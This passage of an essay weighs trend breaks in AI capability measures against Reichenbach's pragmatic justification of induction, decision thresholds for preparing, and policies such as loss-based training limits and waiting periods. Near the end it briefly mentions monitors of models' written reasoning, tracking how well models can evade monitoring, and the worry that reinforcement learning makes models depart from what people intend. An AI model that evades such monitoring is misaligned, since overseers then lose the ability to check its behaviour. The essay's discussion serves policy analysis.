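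In a note of 5 December 2026, Kinniment and two METR colleagues proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better prediction at some times and mostly from better use of output at others. The capability indices measure both kinds of progress because they let models write as much as they need, while loss measures only prediction.

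For example, suppose better use of output added 12 points to a capability index in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, and that these contributions were reversed in 2026. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, but loss would be almost flat in 2025 and fall quickly in 2026. METR's researchers offer the explanation only as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than their full reports.

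Some independent evidence suggests that loss doesn't capture a large part of progress. Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores for such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether it also holds for the leading companies' private models.

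The disagreement is wider for the work that people actually want done. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from the Epoch index with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for the best model from any company on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

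METR would expect some of the difference in level, since it has always warned that models do worse on messy tasks. The difference could also be exaggerated because Naam's benchmark horizons were converted from another index rather than measured directly. Some real requests may also be impossible for any model, an objection that Naam discusses. If a quarter of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% success. The slower growth matters more to forecasters, because it suggests that the benchmark trend might not carry over to real work even after correcting for the difference in level. But four months is too short a period to establish that.

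### Two ways to explain a break

A forecaster who accepts that a trend has changed still needs to know whether the new slope will last. Most of the argument about the 2026 data is over this question, and the answer depends on what caused the change.

One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal records and found that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), growth in the computing power used for training had not sped up, which removes one obvious alternative.

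The other explanation is that work already underway happened to pay off at the same time. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" for OpenAI's loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off together. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply those two years of ordinary progress and its unused computing power within a few months.

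The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar case about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The best scores on the Epoch index began rising faster in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models showed no change. The pace of Anthropic's models doubled in a similar way in late 2025. So each company has doubled its pace once, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change in 2024 to AI doing the research, because AI agents were not yet good enough.

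If AI caused the break in OpenAI's loss, the fall of 0.156 a year should continue or steepen. If a backlog caused it, the burst made up for progress delayed in earlier years, and the average fall over the whole record, a little under 0.05 a year, is a better guide. Reichenbach's rule would give the same figure with or without a backlog, because it ignores the order of the data.

Anthropic's loss curve suggests that both explanations may be partly right. Its loss had not stalled before 2026, so its acceleration is hard to attribute to a pretraining backlog like OpenAI's. But its acceleration was milder than OpenAI's, as one would expect if some of OpenAI's sudden improvement was catching up. Another year of models from both companies should make the answer clearer.

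So far, estimates of the new slopes depend heavily on a few models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own analysis after the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break was placed at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it was placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's later graph with different selections of models and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted well.

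Forecasts can depend heavily on such judgments. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier, giving 2027 as the likely date for AI that can replace the best human researchers, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so it was relying on a cause as well as a trend. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the same scores justify a much smaller revision. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes OpenAI's loss data, which appeared after the revision, as showing remarkable acceleration.

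Davidson also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is less confident about what would follow. The argument for runaway progress requires a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models, and each round takes less time than the last. A doubling of pace at one company is some evidence for this loop, but does not show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.

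### Counting the misses

People who extended AI trends were right that progress would continue, and anyone who expected no further improvement did worse on every series. The Epoch index also supports extending trends, since it settled into a steady new slope after its break. Trend forecasts were less accurate about how much the figures would change. Within a year or two, forecasts from the old trends in time horizons, the Epoch index and OpenAI's loss were all much too low, and nothing in the earlier data signalled the breaks.

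Those who call AI radically new can fairly say that the ranges around these forecasts were too narrow, but they have less support for the claim that the past was no guide. Researchers have linked the breaks to causes that people can investigate, such as identifiable changes in training or AI's own contribution to research. The old trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, would still have been within a factor of two for seven months after the change.

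Sceptics such as Naam argue instead that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Errors in benchmark forecasts give them little support, because most were underestimates. A forecast that was too low for METR's tasks may still have been too high for ordinary work, but only better data on ordinary work could show that.

In Briesen's terms, a method's hit rate falls with every miss, whether the forecast was too high or too low. If agents end 2026 with a horizon of 100 hours, Cotra's forecast of 24 hours will have been wrong by a factor of about four, just as it would have been if the true figure were six. That result would support the belief that AI is improving quickly, but it would also count against the method that produced the forecast.

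Adding an upward correction to every trend would be another induction, from the errors of past forecasts to the errors of future ones, and there is little evidence to support it. The 2024 accelerations in time horizons, mathematics and the Epoch index all came with the first reasoning models, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

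## Whether the argument justifies acting on a forecast

A forecasting method with a poor record may still be a good enough basis for a decision if preparing takes few resources and being caught unprepared would do serious harm. Reichenbach's argument cannot settle such decisions by itself, because it concerns which rule of prediction to adopt. Someone who delays a product or passes a law because of a forecast also stands to lose something if that one prediction is wrong.

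The fisherman whom Reichenbach advised to cast his net had almost nothing to lose. In a passage that Shaffer quotes, Reichenbach also recommended a more finely meshed net, because it improves the chances of a catch even if nobody knows whether there are any fish. But a finer net presumably costs more, and a man who spends his savings on one and finds no fish is worse off than if he had stayed at home. Reichenbach seems to have treated wasted effort as the worst possible outcome, since he wrote that if people try induction and fail, "our trial was in vain".

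Shaffer compares induction to a metal detector, which can be good at detecting metal even in a world that contains none. Reichenbach showed that his rule finds limits where they exist, but not that any exist. A detector's ability to find metal is reason enough to try it for someone who already owns one and has a free afternoon, but someone deciding whether to buy one also needs to know how likely the ground is to contain metal.

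### When preparing is not always better

Shaffer's *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction* (2017) gives the argument a formal basis in two principles of decision theory. According to the dominance principle, people should choose an option that does at least as well as the alternatives in every possible state of the world, and better in some. According to the minimax principle, they should choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Neither principle requires estimating how likely each state is. In Salmon's table, dominance favours induction, but minimax merely permits it, since every method can fail.

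Decisions based on forecasts rarely have this form. Suppose preparing for a technology costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 10 if a trend continues. If the trend stops, there is no loss to avert.

| Policy | The trend continues | The trend stops |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Cost of 1 | Cost of 1 |
| Do not prepare | Cost of 10 | No cost |

Preparing is better in one column and worse in the other, so dominance gives no advice. Minimax favours preparing, but it would do so even if preparing cost 9.9 and the trend had one chance in a million of continuing. Most people would want to know that chance first. If it is p, doing nothing costs 10p on average, so preparing is worth its cost of 1 only if p is greater than 0.1. More generally, if preparing costs C and averts a share s of a loss L, it is worthwhile when

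p > C/(s × L).

If the preparations would avert only half of the loss of 10, for example, p must exceed 0.2.

With thresholds this low, preparing can be the right choice even if the best prediction is that the trend will stop. *Pragmatic Justification* (1964) had already pointed out that a rule can succeed often without being useful to adopt, and can be useful to adopt without succeeding often. It describes "Fair Weather Optimists", who treat every new rainy day as the first of two, although rain seldom lasts two days, and whose method works well for that very reason. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one rainy day in five is followed by another, carrying a coat counts as a loss of 1, and getting soaked counts as a loss of 10. People who always expect more rain are wrong 80% of the time but never lose more than 1, while people who always expect the rain to stop are right 80% of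 the time but lose 2 on average.

### Desperation arguments

*Going For Broke* (Cohen, 2010) compares Reichenbach's reasoning with arguments for taking risks that people would normally refuse. An ice hockey team that is one goal down near the end of a game may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. This makes the team more likely to score, but even more likely to concede. The swap would be foolish in the middle of the game, but at the end, losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

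In a harder case, a bridge player can fulfil her contract only if the opponent on her right holds a certain king, but the bidding suggests that the other opponent has it. She may still play as if the king were on her right, because she can't fulfil the contract otherwise. But in some forms of the game, failing by two tricks loses many more points than failing by one, so it may be better to accept failing by one than to risk failing by two.

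Cohen finds the argument for induction less desperate than these. Philosophers have discussed the problem for centuries and have no deadline. They have no probabilities to override, and defeat has no degrees, so a cautious failure would be no better than a bold one. Reichenbach said that our lives are at stake in everyday inductions, but refusing to eat is no safer than trusting food.

Someone who acts on a technology forecast is more like the bridge player. There may be a deadline, the history of other technologies may suggest that the trend will end, and some mistakes do more harm than others. So being the best guide available is not enough to justify acting on the trend. Cohen's bridge player also shows that people can act on an assumption without believing it, so a government can prepare for a trend to continue while thinking that it probably won't.

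### Where the chance comes from

A blind posit has no known probability to compare with a threshold of 0.1. The probability has to come from the record of similar trends or of the forecasting method. The cost studies imply that a five-year trend forecast for technologies as erratic as solar modules or computer memory has about a 35% to 75% chance of being right to within a factor of two. Halving the lower figure to allow for technologies that disappeared would still leave it above 0.1. But if preparing cost 5 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.5, and the decision would depend on which technology the new one resembled.

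Someone deciding whether to prepare for a technology needs to know the chance that it will advance at least far enough to cause the loss. A hit rate does not quite measure this, because it counts forecasts that were too low as failures. Most of the recent misses in AI were underestimates, which count against the forecasting method but not against a decision to prepare based on it. Faster progress than forecast could still leave the preparations inadequate, which would lower s and raise the threshold.

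A low threshold also makes it harder for sceptics to justify inaction. In the example, people who refuse to prepare must be at least 90% confident that the trend will stop. Someone who says the past gives no guidance about a technology has little basis for such a confident forecast.

This reasoning becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 10, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. No record of past technologies is long enough to show whether the true chance is higher or lower than that, so the decision depends on the probability someone assumes.

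Even a well-supported probability relies on a posit, because a figure of 35% is useful only if future trends behave roughly like past ones.

### One draw from the pack

Knowing the frequency does not fully settle how to act in a single case. In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a man who must draw a card from one of two packs and will never draw again. One pack contains 25 red cards and one black, and the other contains 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery.

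He should obviously choose the pack that is mostly red. But Peirce understood probability as a long-run frequency, and this man will draw only once. Although about 96% of draws from that pack are red, nothing follows about his one card, and he will have no chance to make up for bad luck.

Peirce concluded that people cannot reason logically if they care only about themselves. Choosing the mostly red pack makes sense as a policy for an unlimited community, because if everyone in this position does so, about 96% of them will be saved. The philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted this in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), because a man facing eternal misery is presumably thinking of himself.

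Reichenbach's answer required less concern for others. He held that a probability strictly belongs to a series, and that people apply it to a single event by transferring its meaning from the general case to the particular one. Someone who always bets on the more probable outcome will be right more often than someone who does not, so each bet is reasonable as part of that practice. The bets can be of different kinds, because a person's decisions about medicine, money and travel also form a series in which good and bad luck can average out.

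Both answers rely on many separate draws. A hospital that recommends the operation with the best record will lose some patients and save more. Forecasts about AI do not always divide into separate cases like this. If every government expects progress to slow and it doesn't, they are all wrong at once. This is like Peirce's whole community sharing a single card, where adding more people would not spread the risk.

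### Errors that end the series

In the same essay, Peirce argued that any gambler who plays long enough must go broke, and that even a careful insurance company will eventually suffer losses that put it out of business. Suppose a policy is right in 95% of decisions, but a single error is fatal. The chance of surviving 20 decisions is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance of surviving 50 is about 8%. Those who survive will have a perfect record, so they cannot learn of the danger from it.

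Reichenbach relied on blind posits because later observations would correct them. An error that leaves no one to make further observations undermines this reason, because nobody can correct the estimate afterward. The physician's patient also faces death if the operation fails, but he would die without it, so the operation risks nothing he could otherwise keep.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the possibility of a fatal error is a reason not to rely on estimates at all. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He thinks the driver should stop, not slow down. His argument requires only that there may be an edge ahead and that stopping is safe, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of when AI will become dangerous.

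Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would dispute the second condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Suppose stopping brings a certain loss of 1 and also a chance q of a different loss of 10. Its average loss is then 1 + 10q, so it is better than continuing only if p exceeds 0.1 + q. Under minimax, continuing would be the better choice, because the worst result of stopping is a loss of 11 instead of 10. When both choices could end in disaster, people have to estimate how likely each disaster is.

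### Acting on the trend

In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, Enoch and Schechter develop an idea inspired by Reichenbach. They hold that people are justified in using a method if it is indispensable to a project that rationality requires of them. Deciding how to act seems to be such a project, and nobody can do it without some expectations about the future. Induction in general may therefore pass this test, but extending one particular trend does not, because people can choose policies that depend very little on that trend.

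The most direct policy is to treat the trend as the best wager and act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly argues that because progress is accelerating, publishing safety practices is no longer enough for companies, and governments need to do more.

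People who accept this policy still have to choose a growth rate. Suppose preparations take 18 months and must be finished by the time AI can do a month of human work, or about 160 hours. If AI's time horizon is 12 hours now, it will reach that point in about 26 months at a doubling time of seven months, or 13 months at a doubling time of three and a half. People can therefore wait eight months to begin if the slower trend holds, but they are already five months late if the faster one does.

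Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to prefer either of these doubling times, and it does not establish how likely either is to continue. Acting directly on a trend therefore requires more evidence than the vindication provides. Less evidence is needed if the same preparations are worthwhile under both doubling times. Larsen and colleagues favour slowing down now mainly because they consider present methods of control, security and society's readiness inadequate. Faster progress would make these existing deficiencies more urgent.

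### Waiting for better evidence

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a classic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a decision cannot be reversed and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even to people who do not mind risk. For example, a country that waits to flood a valley for a dam can still build the dam later, but it cannot undo the flooding.

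Suppose people can learn within a year whether the trend will continue, but preparing then would cost 3 instead of 1. If p is the probability that the trend continues, waiting costs 3p on average, because people pay 3 if it continues and nothing if it stops. Preparing now is better only if p exceeds one third, a much higher threshold than 0.1. For the breaks of 2026, another year of data might show whether AI caused the acceleration or companies were catching up on delayed work, so the data could be worth waiting for.

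The loss might arrive before the evidence does. If there is an even chance of that, waiting loses 10 half the time and 3 the other half when the trend continues, so the expected loss from waiting is 6.5p and the threshold falls to about 0.15. The evidence may also be unclear when it comes, because AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues write in their title. Arrow and Fisher's argument can support acting as well as waiting, because a catastrophe is irreversible too.

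People who wait because they distrust the trend are still predicting that they will have time to respond, which is least likely if the trend continues or speeds up. Unlike suspending judgment about a theoretical question, waiting has consequences that depend on how the trend develops.

People who wait before acting on a forecast also need a way to respond quickly. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. The article notes that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, though no treaty obliges them to. If nobody arranges this in advance, those who wait may not have the option to slow or pause development later.

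### Measures that do well either way

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND developed robust decision-making, a method for decisions in which experts cannot agree on probabilities, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use computers to simulate a plan in a very large number of possible futures, without having to choose the most likely one first. They look for the futures in which the plan fails, change it, and repeat the process until the plan does reasonably well in most of the simulated futures.

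Making society more resilient to many kinds of shock follows a similar idea. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. They also call for institutional reform.

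Some resilience measures would be useful even if AI stopped improving. According to Anthropic's policy paper, current models can already find serious software vulnerabilities on a large scale, so a hospital would benefit from repairing its systems now. Suppose such measures cost 1 but also save 1 by preventing ordinary failures, and would reduce the loss from a continuing trend from 10 to 4. Compared with doing nothing, they make no difference if the trend stops and save 6 if it continues. The measures therefore dominate doing nothing, and we can choose them without estimating p, just as Reichenbach's argument was supposed to let us choose induction without knowing whether it would succeed.

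Even these measures rely on inductions, for example that repaired software will remain harder to attack, but they do not rely on the AI trend or on a vindication of extending it. They still leave a loss of 4, and spending another 1 to avert it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.25. Resilience can therefore postpone the question about the trend and make it less urgent, but cannot always remove it.

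The simulations also include only futures that somebody has thought of. A plan that does well in a million variations of familiar scenarios may fail in a scenario nobody imagined, and people who believe in radical novelty expect that kind of scenario. General measures such as reserves, backup systems and staff who can change tasks are probably better preparation for it than plans for particular dangers.

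### Limits tied to measurements

The remaining policy is to decide now what to do if a measurement reaches a certain level. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's account of its pretraining loss, Pachocki (2026) proposes using the loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not train models beyond a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is developing a replacement for the monitors now used to read a model's written reasoning.

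A limit of this kind can adapt to a trend break without the developers having to predict it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace of 0.022 a year, but less than five months at the pace that Cotra, Denain and their colleague found for 2026. If the safety milestone takes two years, a limit at 0.70 would cause no delay at the old pace and a delay of about 19 months at the new one.

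This works only if the measurement tracks the danger. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss per token. If the total loss on a passage is 100, the average is 1.0 for a model that divides the passage into 100 tokens and 0.8 for one that divides it into 125. A shared limit would need a fairer unit, such as loss per character.

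Loss also leaves out what models learn after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports an example from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that a limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

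Companies might also manipulate the measurement. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods during a pause, then use them all when the limit was lifted. OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 may have been a small example, if it came from two years of delayed progress. The researchers still think the proposal would help, because extra time now may matter more than the faster progress it causes later.

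Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

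Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 75 days after Opus 4.5. If each model did all the work on its successor, a 14-day wait would lengthen that interval to about 89 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to about 135 to 165. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the work. Like a limit on loss, the rule applies whether progress speeds up or slows down, so it does not depend on a forecast of the next model's abilities, though someone must still judge whether a model advances the frontier.

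Deciding where to set the limit is harder. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from recent progress, and Pachocki admits to not knowing which abilities will appear there. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A measured limit removes the need to forecast when models will reach a given level, but someone must still forecast what they will be able to do there. Reichenbach's argument supports this forecast no more than it supports a forecast over time. A limit at the present level would avoid the problem. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of Pachocki's proposal in which companies would not train models with a loss below the present level for at least the next few months. They judge it good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing progress.
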